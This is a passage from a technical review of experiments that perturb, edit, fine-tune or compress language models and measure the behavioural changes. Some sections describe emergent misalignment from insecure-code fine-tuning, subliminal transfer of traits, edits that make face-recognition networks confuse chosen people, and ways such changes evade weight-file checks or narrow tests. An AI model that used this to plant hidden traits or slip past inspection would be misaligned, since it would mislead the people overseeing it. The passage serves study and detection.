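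Voting alone accounts for much of the gain in the stronger model. Gan and Isola had compared RandOpt with a vote over ordinary samples from the unmodified model, and reported 85.0% for RandOpt and 66.8% for the vote on Countdown. Dufour and colleagues used Gan and Isola's released code and obtained 91.8% for RandOpt and 92.0% for the vote. Selection still mattered for weaker models. With the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the same vote scored 24.9%, compared with 33.2% for noise in the weights and 40.4% for noise in the logits. Selection is possible because each copy keeps the same noise from one question to the next, so its practice score can help predict its later performance, whereas ordinary sampling draws new random numbers every time.

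### The first-order argument

Dufour and colleagues also explain why noise in the weights and noise in the logits might act alike. If the noise is small enough, the logits change in proportion to it:

ℓ(θ + σε) ≈ ℓ(θ) + σJε

Here ℓ is the list of logits for a given text, σ is the size of the noise, and J is a table giving the change in each logit per unit change in each weight. On this view, a noisy copy performs the same computation as the original, but with shifted logits.

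The approximation was tested at places in a text where noise in the weights changed the model's top token. The measure was how often the formula predicted the same new token.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Changed tokens that the formula predicts |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

The formula works well at 0.001, the size of weight noise Dufour and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Gan and Isola measured solution density at 0.005, where the formula would miss most of the changed tokens. Even for small noise, the argument doesn't show that the two methods are equivalent. The shift Jε depends on the text through J, whereas the random numbers added directly to the logits are the same for every text. The evidence that this difference matters little comes from the accuracy results, not the formula.

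### What survives of each claim

RandOpt's gains are real, but they are no longer good evidence for experts hidden near the original weights, because a method that never changes the weights does about as well. Other measurements by Dufour and colleagues also count against the idea. On Countdown, the best single noisy copy of OLMo gained 11 points on the practice questions but only 2.4 on new ones. On 200 new questions, selected copies averaged 69.7%, copies chosen at random averaged 69.4%, and the original scored 67.7%. Most of the selected copies' apparent improvement therefore came from luck on the practice questions.

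Gan and Isola's finding on solution density holds up better. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, and did not dispute that larger models tolerate noise more often. But their results suggest a different explanation for the density. When they added noise to certain single matrices in OLMo, between 92% and 98% of the copies beat the original on the practice questions. If almost any disturbance helps, the original probably has some weakness that many different changes can fix, such as a habit in how it writes its answers, and the copies need not each have a different expertise.

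The claim about specialists remains open. Dufour and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of rankings across seven tasks, and their test of selected copies used less noise and only one task.

Their experiments also include a clear case where the score does not reveal how behaviour changed. The chemistry task asks for the type of a reaction, and always naming the most common type would score 31.9%. Under the original conditions, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model scored 6.3% before any noise, and both kinds of noise raised this to exactly 31.9%. In a related run, noise in the weights made this model name the most common type on 76% of questions. A tester who saw only the accuracy might conclude that the model had learned some chemistry. The logit method also matters to anyone who checks a deployed model by comparing weight files, because an operator could apply it in the serving code without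 changing the file.

In one image model, noise in the weights had almost no effect on accuracy and did not uncover better representations. Dufour and colleagues added noise to all 6.7 billion weights of DINOv3 and trained a new linear probe on each noisy copy. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the combined accuracy of the selected copies matched the original's 88.4%. On two sets chosen to differ from the probe's training data, noise in the weights raised the lowest group accuracy by at most 1 point, compared with 5 to 6 points for noise in the logits.

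### Sweeping one weight at a time

Adding random noise to a network's weights shows only the average effect of many possible edits. An experimenter can learn more about the network's structure with a *weight sweep*, which involves gradually changing one weight across a range of values and recording how the output changes.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, used sweeps to compare networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces a picture that shows its output for all these inputs. Each hidden neuron's activations can be drawn the same way, so the whole computation is visible.

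One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. After each choice, an evolutionary program made random changes to the chosen networks and sometimes added neurons. One line of descent led to a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then trained a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, starting from random weights, and its picture looks identical to the original.

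The hidden neurons differ between the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetric patterns appear in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden patterns are irregular and patchy, and only the final output is symmetric.

In weight sweeps of the evolved network, changing a single weight could widen the mouth or close one eye while the picture remained a recognizable skull. Sweeps of the trained network distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry.

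A much smaller example shows how this can happen. The functions

y = w|x| and y = a · ReLU(x) + b · ReLU(−x)

give the same output for every x when w, a and b are all 1. Raising w to 1.1 changes both sides equally, so the first function stays symmetric. Raising a to 1.1 changes only the right side of the second. The first function contains the symmetry as a rule, while the second is symmetric only because two separate weights happen to be equal.

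Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure *fractured* because it handles one idea in several disconnected places. They call a structure *entangled* if changing one feature also disturbs others that should be independent. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations", and that these make a network worse at learning and at handling unfamiliar cases.

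The contrast between the networks seems to hold beyond the printed examples. Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to print, trying to show each network at its best while staying representative, but they also released the complete set. They found the same pattern in two other pictures. It also held when they moved many weights together in random directions, which answers the objection that the trained network might look orderly if its neurons were combined differently. Networks with ordinary ReLU neurons were fractured too.

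### From small pictures to large models

The experiment is strong evidence that networks of this size can produce the same output yet respond very differently to later edits, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. The trained network learned a single picture, so it had no other examples that might have rewarded treating symmetry as a general rule. Kumar and colleagues ask whether a network trained on many skulls would learn such a rule, and leave that experiment to future work. The evolved network also had an unusual history, since its ancestors produced symmetric images long before those images looked like a skull.

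Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural and comes from older systems. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but couldn't do the same with words in a sentence. Such failures fit the hypothesis, but a model could also fail because it was trained less on one version of the task. Success doesn't rule out a fractured structure either, as the trained skull network shows.

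Studies of internal computation give more direct evidence of fracture. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, which found that the model tracked the board using many narrow rules. They also cite work showing that language models do arithmetic partly by combining rules that each apply only to a certain range of numbers. These examples show that fracture occurs in trained models, but not how common or harmful it is.

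Nobody can view a language model's output on every input, so a sweep of a large model has to rely on test scores. Gan and Isola's noisy copies are the nearest equivalent to such a sweep so far. The larger models often kept their scores under noise. This does not necessarily contradict the picture of a network that breaks down when disturbed, because a score can stay the same even when answers change, whereas a distorted skull is easy to see. The copies' rankings on different tasks were unrelated, but this does not show whether a model's abilities are well separated or tangled together, because random noise could produce unrelated rankings in either case.

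## Experiments that change a few chosen weights or fine-tune briefly

Adding random noise to the weights shows how a model responds to an average edit, but few real edits are random. Training moves the weights in directions that lower the loss, and someone repairing or attacking a model can search for the weights with the largest effect.

### Typical and most sensitive directions

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random and chosen weight changes of the same size in open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They moved each model's weights in a random direction and tested it on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. They then searched for the most damaging direction and found that every score had already reached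 its lowest level at the shortest distance tested.

The flat region around the original weights depends partly on how behaviour is measured. Random edits within it left the score unchanged, but the models often reached the same result in different words, and measures based on output probabilities changed smoothly.

Fine-tuning directions fell between the two extremes. Moving the weights of Qwen2.5-7B toward those of a version its developer had trained further did about as little harm as moving them in a random direction. Scores fell sooner in the direction produced by fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Brief fine-tuning on harmful examples can weaken a model's safety training while its other scores stay about the same.

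Chen and colleagues also prove that a model that tolerates random noise must tolerate any chosen edit that is short enough. Let p be the average score, between 0 and 1, of copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every weight. After any edit of length r, the average score of the noisy copies is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, they use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The guaranteed score then drops to 0.5 once r reaches 0.0038. The noise itself moves a model with 7.6 billion weights by about 260, so the guarantee only covers chosen edits roughly 70,000 times shorter than the noise. Changing a single weight by 0.004 would already exceed that limit.

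### Super weights

Setting a single weight to zero can severely damage some models. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this to one weight in Llama-7B. The model then wrote gibberish, and its average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. When they kept this weight and removed the 7,000 largest others, accuracy was still 69.2%. They call such weights *super weights*, and list between one and six for each model. The paper describes the damaged model as reduced to guessing, which is slightly too strong, because the model still answered 39.6% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a science test where guessing would score about 25%.

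Llama-7B's super weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies an unusually large activation to produce an even larger one. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry this value through the rest of the network, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrinks the activation by 75% and makes the model favour common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the model without the super weight ranked "the" first, at 9.0%. Restoring the large activation without restoring the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways.

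In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in five other models, and all five collapsed. The table combines the two papers' perplexity results on WikiText-2, a standard text.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 super weight | 5.67 | 1,211 |
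| Llama-7B | 7,000 other large weights | 5.67 | 6.08 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 super weights | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 super weights | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 super weights | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 super weight | 8.08 | infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 super weights | 7.44 | infinite |

These edits move the model a very short distance in parameter space. The largest weights in OLMo-1B have a magnitude of about 0.83, so removing two weights moves the model a Euclidean distance of at most 1.2. Noise of the size Gan and Isola used would move a model this large by about 180.

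Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights do not exist in every language model, but their evidence is weak. In five further models, they removed the two largest weights from the relevant type of layer and found no effect. Yu and colleagues had found super weights by looking for spikes in the activations, and had pointed out that the super weight is not the largest weight. The five models may therefore have super weights that a search by size missed.

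The same paper reports fine-tuning only a few of the weights in OLMo-1B, which initially had 60.7% accuracy on ARC-Easy. Training 4,096 weights that the paper classes as super weights reduced this to 26.3%, but training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised it to 64.2%, in a single run. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the 4,096 must simply be large weights. The comparison still shows that training the same number of weights can have opposite effects, depending on which weights are chosen.

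Sensitivity also varies between models of similar size. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA-8B, which writes by filling in masked words rather than from left to right, fell into repetitive loops when the researchers removed one coordinate of its activation vectors. Removing the most active coordinate in Llama-3.1-8B only slightly reduced its accuracy on a small set of maths problems.

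A damaged model can also recover its performance without recovering its original computation. In a forum post, *Superweight Surgery*, an experimenter deleted a super weight from OLMo-1B and trained a small patch to one row of weights. The patch restored about 93% of the lost performance, but it worked differently from the original weight. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) reports that changing a handful of chosen bits can disable a network, while flipping the signs of up to 100,000 random weights often has little effect.

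### Emergent misalignment

Brief fine-tuning on narrow data can change a model in ways that are harder to detect than the loss of a super weight, which would show up in almost any test. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

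*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen experiment, they found a rate of 6.6% (95% interval 4.3% to 10.1%). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes two controls from the original study. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that was presented as educational. Insecure code therefore did not cause the effect unless the context made it seem harmful.

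Drake and Eberstadt then tested whether the effect depends on how the fine-tuning changes the weights. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code, using LoRA at several ranks. A higher rank lets the weight change combine more row-times-column patterns. They asked each model eight open questions, collected 800 answers and had another language model judge them. The table gives the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned, and how often the model wrote insecure code.

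| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 93% | 5.4% |

The most restricted edit, LoRA at rank 32, had the largest effect outside programming. In the main comparison, LoRA training on insecure code produced 3.4% misaligned answers, compared with about 0.1% after training on secure code. Full fine-tuning on insecure code, which can change every weight freely, produced 0.3%, and the difference from its secure-code control was too small to distinguish from zero.

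Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank edit has too little freedom to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it instead strengthens a misaligned "persona" that the model already contains and that also produces such code. But low rank isn't sufficient for emergent misalignment, since the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of the model gave at most about 2% misaligned answers at every rank. It isn't necessary either, since full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice produced 22.1% misaligned answers, compared with 1.0% for good medical advice.

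Fine-tuning also changed the models' behaviour in other ways. As the rank rose from 1 to 64, the share of answers in prose fell from about 80% to 12%, because the models increasingly answered ordinary questions with code. Anyone chatting with the rank-64 model would soon notice this, even though it gave few misaligned answers. The rank-1 model rarely wrote insecure code, so a tester who checked only its programming could easily miss what had changed.

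Emergent misalignment is not hard to find with the right questions. If a model gives misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, sampling 87 independent answers gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Unlike a cryptographic backdoor, the behaviour does not depend on a secret trigger.

### Subliminal learning

The training data in emergent misalignment contain something visibly wrong, but Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In their experiments, a "teacher" model that strongly favoured an animal, such as cats, continued sequences of random numbers. The researchers removed anything that was not a number, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before fine-tuning.

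They also proved a theorem about one small training step, for a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher takes a small step Δ_T that lowers some loss, such as one that rewards liking cats. Its outputs on any input then change by approximately JΔ_T, where J is the table of how much each output responds to each weight. The student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With η as the size of the training step, this moves its weights by

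Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

and therefore

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

To a first approximation, the student never moves away from the teacher. The student's loss on the teacher's original task falls or stays the same, even if its training inputs are unrelated to that task.

A small network shows why the starting weights matter. It has one hidden activation, h = wx, and two outputs, a "trait" uh and a "number" vh. The weights w, u and v all start at 1. Training one copy, the teacher, to increase the trait raises w and u to 1.01, so for x = 1 its trait output is 1.0201 and its number output is 1.01. A student with the original weights then learns to match only the teacher's number output. Its w and v rise to about 1.005, which also raises its trait output to about 1.005, a quarter of the teacher's increase. A student with a separate hidden neuron for each output could give the same outputs before training,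 but learning the number would leave its trait output at exactly 1.

This fits what Cloud and colleagues found in language models, where the effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. But the theorem covers only one small step, and it allows the effect to be zero. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training and that the student matches its outputs directly, whereas in many experiments the teacher gets its trait from a prompt and the student is trained on sampled text.

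Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, investigated when subliminal learning fails. They prompted each teacher to favour an animal, trained a student on 10,000 number sequences, and measured how often the student's answers to 50 questions mentioned that animal. In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the rate for wolves rose from a baseline of 8.9% to 20.8% after training with LoRA at rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 10.3% at rank 512. The best rank differed between animals, and dolphins showed no effect at any rank. Full fine-tuning removed the effect, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1.

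The system prompt mattered just as much. The wolf rates above come from students trained and tested with the same default prompt, which begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. When Nief and colleagues tested the same students without a system prompt, the rate never exceeded 13.1%. They also switched the LoRA edit on or off for individual tokens. Applying the edit only to the word "Qwen" in the prompt preserved most of the effect for cats and eagles, while applying it to every other token nearly eliminated the effect. A tester who omitted the default prompt could therefore miss a preference that users would see.

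These experiments do not establish that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues obtained their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public, and the theorem does not require low-rank edits. Full fine-tuning may be flexible enough for the student to learn the number patterns without the trait, as Drake and Eberstadt suggest for insecure code, but this is a conjecture. Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that learning the trait depends on the few places in the data where the student and teacher would predict different tokens, and that excluding those tokens from training removes the effect.

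### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

Changes that a test of behaviour misses may still show in the activations. Drake and Eberstadt measured how far fine-tuning moved their models' average activations along two directions. The first points from the instruction-trained model back to the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The second, the "persona" direction, is the average activation during misaligned answers minus the average during aligned ones.

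Every version of the instruction-trained model moved strongly towards the base model, whether it was trained on secure or insecure code. The change had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.80 with the direction towards the base model, so that direction accounts for roughly 60% of the change's squared length. LoRA training on insecure code also moved the model towards the persona, but with a cosine similarity of only 0.11, or about 1% of the squared length. The shift towards the base model was therefore the largest part of the change, but it did not distinguish the misaligned model from the harmless ones.

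The total size of the change was also a poor indicator of misalignment. Full fine-tuning moved the activations about 1.75 times as far as LoRA at rank 1, but almost none of the fully fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Full fine-tuning also moved the model slightly away from the persona, whether or not the training code was secure.

The persona direction affects behaviour. Adding it to another model with the same pretraining produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of equal length. Removing it from a model trained on overtly harmful data cut the rate from 21% to 10%. But when the researchers pushed a model away from the direction during training on bad medical advice, the rate rose from about 24% to about 50% in three separate runs, so the direction does not fully explain what makes a model misaligned. The researchers had also derived the direction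 from models they already knew to be misaligned. An inspector without such examples would not know which 1% of the change to examine.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated text, then added that average to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. The resulting text resembled the fine-tuning data. This worked on models with emergent misalignment, subliminally learned traits or planted false facts.

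Minder and colleagues also cautioned that this success may not be typical. Researchers often make such test models by training repeatedly on one narrow kind of data, which may leave an unusually strong and constant trace. Most of the trace disappeared when Minder's team mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Developers usually fine-tune commercial models on far more varied data, so the method may reveal much less about those models.

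An inspector without the original model can sometimes detect an edit by comparing layers within the edited one. In *WIP*, a working draft, Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) consider face-recognition networks where someone has edited only the last layer, making the network confuse chosen people but remain accurate on everyone else. Their method flags a pair of photographs when the last layer and an earlier layer give different answers about whether the photographs show the same person. With the threshold set for one false alarm per 1,000 unaffected pairs, the method caught over 95% of affected pairs across 1,000 edited networks. At that false-alarm rate, an airport making a million comparisons a day would still get about 1,000 false alarms daily. The method also requires the earlier layers to be intact, and it can flag affected people only once their photographs are presented.

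### Finding the smallest repair

Sensitivity to small weight changes makes models fragile, but it also lets people correct a mistake with a small edit. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest weight change that gives chosen inputs the required labels. Their method uses verification software, which normally takes a fixed network and either proves that no input in a given range breaks a rule or returns an input that does.

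To use this software for repairs, they fix the input and let the weights vary. If the edit affects only one layer, the activations entering that layer stay the same, so the possible weight changes can serve as the inputs to a new network. The software then determines whether any change within a given limit would correct the label. Repeating this with larger and smaller limits finds the smallest limit that works. When several layers can change, their weight changes multiply one another, which the software cannot handle.

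The example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs. For the input (3, 4), the outputs are −2 and 2, so the network predicts label 2. Suppose the owner wants label 1 to score at least as high as label 2, but can change only the first layer. At least one weight must then change by 2/7 (about 0.29) or more. Reducing both incoming weights of the second hidden neuron by 2/7 is enough, because it makes that neuron's activation zero and the two outputs tie at 0.

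The repair is provably minimal, but it can still have side effects. For the input (2, 3), the original outputs were −1 and 1, and the edit makes these tie at 0 as well, although the repair did not require this change. Goldberger and colleagues argue that a minimal edit is less likely to disturb other behaviour, which is a reasonable rule of thumb but is not part of the proof. To repair a wider range of inputs, they verify the edited network, add any new failures to the list of inputs to fix and search again. They applied this to a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. In the worst case, the time required grows exponentially with network size, so the method is far from usable on large language models.

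### Side effects of editing facts

Researchers have developed faster methods for correcting individual facts in language models, without such proofs. One approach, which Meng and colleagues introduced as ROME in 2022, makes a rank-one change to a single weight matrix. Evans and Tanner's formula for the smallest single-layer edit shows why this can affect other facts. If z is the activation for the fact to be changed, and d is the desired change in the layer's output, then any other activation z′ also produces a change of

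d (z · z′) / ‖z‖²

An activation at right angles to z is unaffected. One with the same length as z and a cosine similarity of 0.5 to z receives half the change, whether or not the two facts are related. ROME therefore uses statistics on typical activations to choose an edit that affects other facts less.

An edit can also change too little. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) found that editing methods often failed to update such related facts consistently. At the other extreme, *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2024) found that a single edit sometimes made a model's performance collapse across unrelated tests.

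## Experiments that compress a model

Compression, unlike fact editing, is an attempt at a neutral change, since it aims to shrink the file without changing how the model behaves. The most common method is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

### How compression changes the weights

With N bits, a weight can take only 2ᴺ different values, which is 16 values for four bits. In the simplest method, called round-to-nearest, a program takes a group of weights and computes a step size from the largest of them:

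Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

It then replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of Δ and stores only the integer that multiplies Δ. If the largest of four weights by absolute value is −0.80, Δ is 0.1 at four bits and 0.00625 at eight.

| Original weight | Stored number, 4 bits | Rounded weight, 4 bits | Rounded weight, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8 | −0.8 | −0.80 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.33125 |
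| 0.07 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.06875 |
| −0.02 | 0 | 0 | −0.01875 |

One large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If this group also contained −8.0, the 4-bit step would be 1.0 and the last three weights in the table would all become zero. Programs therefore use small groups. When Khan and Tiwari rounded their decision model to four bits, 76% of its decisions changed with one step size per weight matrix, and 5.5% changed with a separate step size for every 32 weights. More elaborate methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to reduce the rounding error.

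Pruning sets some weights to zero, often the smallest ones, or deletes whole layers. Low-rank compression keeps only the strongest row-times-column patterns in a weight matrix, which take less space to store than the full matrix.

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 35 at 4 bits, so the saving often determines whether someone can run it at all. Khan and Tiwari say, without giving a figure, that nearly every model people run on their own machines is quantized. Developers usually approve a compressed copy if its benchmark accuracy is close to the original's. Some copies may not even get that check. Khan and Tiwari found at least nine 8-bit copies of their decision model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but no study of how the copies' decisions had changed, though they did not read the copies' own descriptions.

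### Equal accuracy, different answers

Dutta and colleagues showed in 2024 that compression can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its accuracy. They applied six quantization schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion weights, and ran seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Only one scheme, which rounded the weights to 8 bits and left the activations alone, caused few flips. Flips were more common on harder tests. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, and 3% to 6% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

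The gains and losses nearly cancel because wrong answers change more easily. On MMLU, this 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the largest Llama model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If the original had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, the compressed copy would change 30 right answers and about 53 wrong ones. Each question has four options, so at least a third of the changed wrong answers should become right. If 20 do, accuracy falls by only one point, although 50 answers have switched between right and wrong.

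Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern when they pruned weights or deleted a model's last layers. Accuracy barely changed at first, while flips rose steadily.

Dutta and colleagues also tested longer answers, because flips would matter little if users could not notice them. GPT-4 scored the models' replies to 80 two-part requests out of ten. The largest Llama model scored 7.43, and its six compressed copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. All five compressed copies of the largest Yi model also scored below their original. But two compressed copies of a smaller Llama model scored about 0.3 higher than their original, which the researchers attribute to noise in GPT-4's scoring. Noise of that size could also explain part of the drops, especially since all six copies of the largest Llama model were compared with a single score for the original.

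The researchers also read the replies and found clear mistakes. When asked to start every sentence with the letter A, the 4-bit Llama copy capitalized the second word of each sentence instead. They describe this reading as subjective and possibly unrepresentative, so it supports the marks but doesn't establish how much quality users would lose.

### Most changed answers were nearly ties

In the 802 altered copies that Felicio measured, the share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation. Her analysis also explains which tokens change. Let ρ be the density of margins near zero, meaning the share of positions per unit of margin, and let s be the average size of the shift in the margin that compression causes. If shifts towards and away from the runner-up are equally common, then for small shifts

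share of changed tokens ≈ ½ρs

The factor of 1/2 appears because only a shift towards the runner-up can change the top token. With ρ = 0.1 and s = 0.2, about 1% of tokens change.

The measurements support this picture. At positions with small margins, a median of 50.4% of the shifts went towards the runner-up. Felicio also simulated random noise in the logits, matched to each copy's KL divergence. The simulation predicted the ratio of changed tokens to total variation with a median error of about 3%. Rounding and most kinds of pruning therefore disturb margins much as random noise would, while deleting layers departs somewhat from this pattern. In a preregistered test on Python code, the ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models, but it fell to 0.91 on code for a model outside the original study.

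Other kinds of model behave similarly. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. If rounding adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the gap m between two answers' scores, the preferred answer changes with probability

Φ(−|m|/σ)

This probability is 16% for a gap of one σ, 2.3% for two and 0.1% for three. In each of 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the changed preferences had a gap below two σ. *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification* (2026) tested networks that decide whether two recordings contain the same voice. After 2-bit rounding, 22% of one network's decisions nearest the threshold changed for the worse, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those far from it.

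Restarting the server also changed some answers, which is another sign of randomness. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's experiments, restarts changed at most 22 answers, while rounding to four bits changed 139 in one model and 136 in the other. A restart altered which near-ties flipped, but the total number of answers changed by rounding varied by at most two.

Better methods make these changes rarer but don't eliminate them. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) stored an 8-billion-weight Qwen model at 5.70 bits per weight. In three sample responses, the compressed model's tokens matched the original's more than 96% of the time.

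Not all of the changes can be dismissed as harmless noise. The noise formula failed for some language models that judge other models' answers. In one case it predicted that 23.6% of judgments would change, but 37.6% did. Many of the changed judgments had gaps of three to five σ, where random noise would change almost none, so rounding must have done more to those models than add random noise.

A change at a near-tie can also do harm if the runner-up is a mistake, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, rather than an equally good phrasing. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) examined the effect of quantization on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Quantization made their existing kinds of mistake more frequent, and only 0.18% of the mistakes were of a new kind. The mistakes were spread across tool names in nearly the same proportions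 as before, with a correlation of 0.97. One model already tended to call plausible tools that did not exist, and the compressed copy did so more often.

### Scores that shift while the answer stays the same

Compression can also move a model closer to a different answer without changing the answer it gives. In one classifier from *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiseleva, 2026), 8-bit rounding changed none of the predicted labels on the test set but moved the boundary between classes. On a two-dimensional slice of the inputs, the Jaccard distance between the old and new boundaries was 0.43, where 0 means they coincide and 1 means they don't overlap. At four bits the distance was 0.97, although accuracy was still 97.3%. Because a boundary is a thin line, even a small shift can remove most of the overlap, so these distances show that the boundary moved but not how far.

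In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) measured the direction of such shifts in models that answer questions about pictures. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 questions of the form "Is there a truck in the image?", and 4-bit rounding changed 265 answers. They then checked whether the scores for "yes" and "no" had moved towards those the original model gave without a real picture. To get these picture-free scores, they replaced the model's internal representation of the picture with a fixed average.

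Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 2 with the picture and trails it by 2 without the picture. If compression reduces the lead to 1.7, the lead has moved 0.3 of the 4 points towards its value without the picture, or 7.5% of the way. LLaVA moved an average of 7.6% when compressed to four bits and 0.9% when compressed to eight.

This does not establish that the compressed model relies less on pictures. The shift largely disappeared or reversed when Saha and colleagues used a plain grey picture as the comparison. Of the answers that changed, 42.6% matched the answer given without a picture, compared with 42.7% when the data were shuffled. Replacing the picture also affected the compressed model slightly more than the original. The researchers then tried choosing which parts of the model to keep at higher precision for each question, but at every storage limit they tried, at least one shuffled control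 did as well or better. The scores clearly shifted, but the researchers did not find a reliable way to use or interpret the shift for single questions.

Khan and T tested whether disagreement between copies of a model at two precisions is a sign of wrong answers, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights and 8,398 multiple-choice questions. They measured each warning signal by the chance that it is higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the smaller model, disagreement scored 0.684, while the spread of the model's own probabilities, which needs no second copy, scored 0.682. Asking the same model again with the options in a different order scored higher, at 0.732. With 3-bit copies, disagreement became a sign that the answer was right, because a nearly random copy disagrees most with confident answers.

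### Unlearned text that returns

Compression can also systematically undo an earlier edit. *Machine unlearning* fine-tunes a model so that it stops reproducing certain material, such as a copyrighted book, without retraining it from scratch. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six unlearning methods on models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. After unlearning with the four methods that included extra training to protect the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding.

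The table scores how closely the models' continuations matched the text of the novels, from 0 to 100. KL penalties and training on related text are two ways to protect the models' other abilities.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent, with a KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Unlearned by negative preference optimization, with a KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
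| Unlearned by negative preference optimization, with training on related text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
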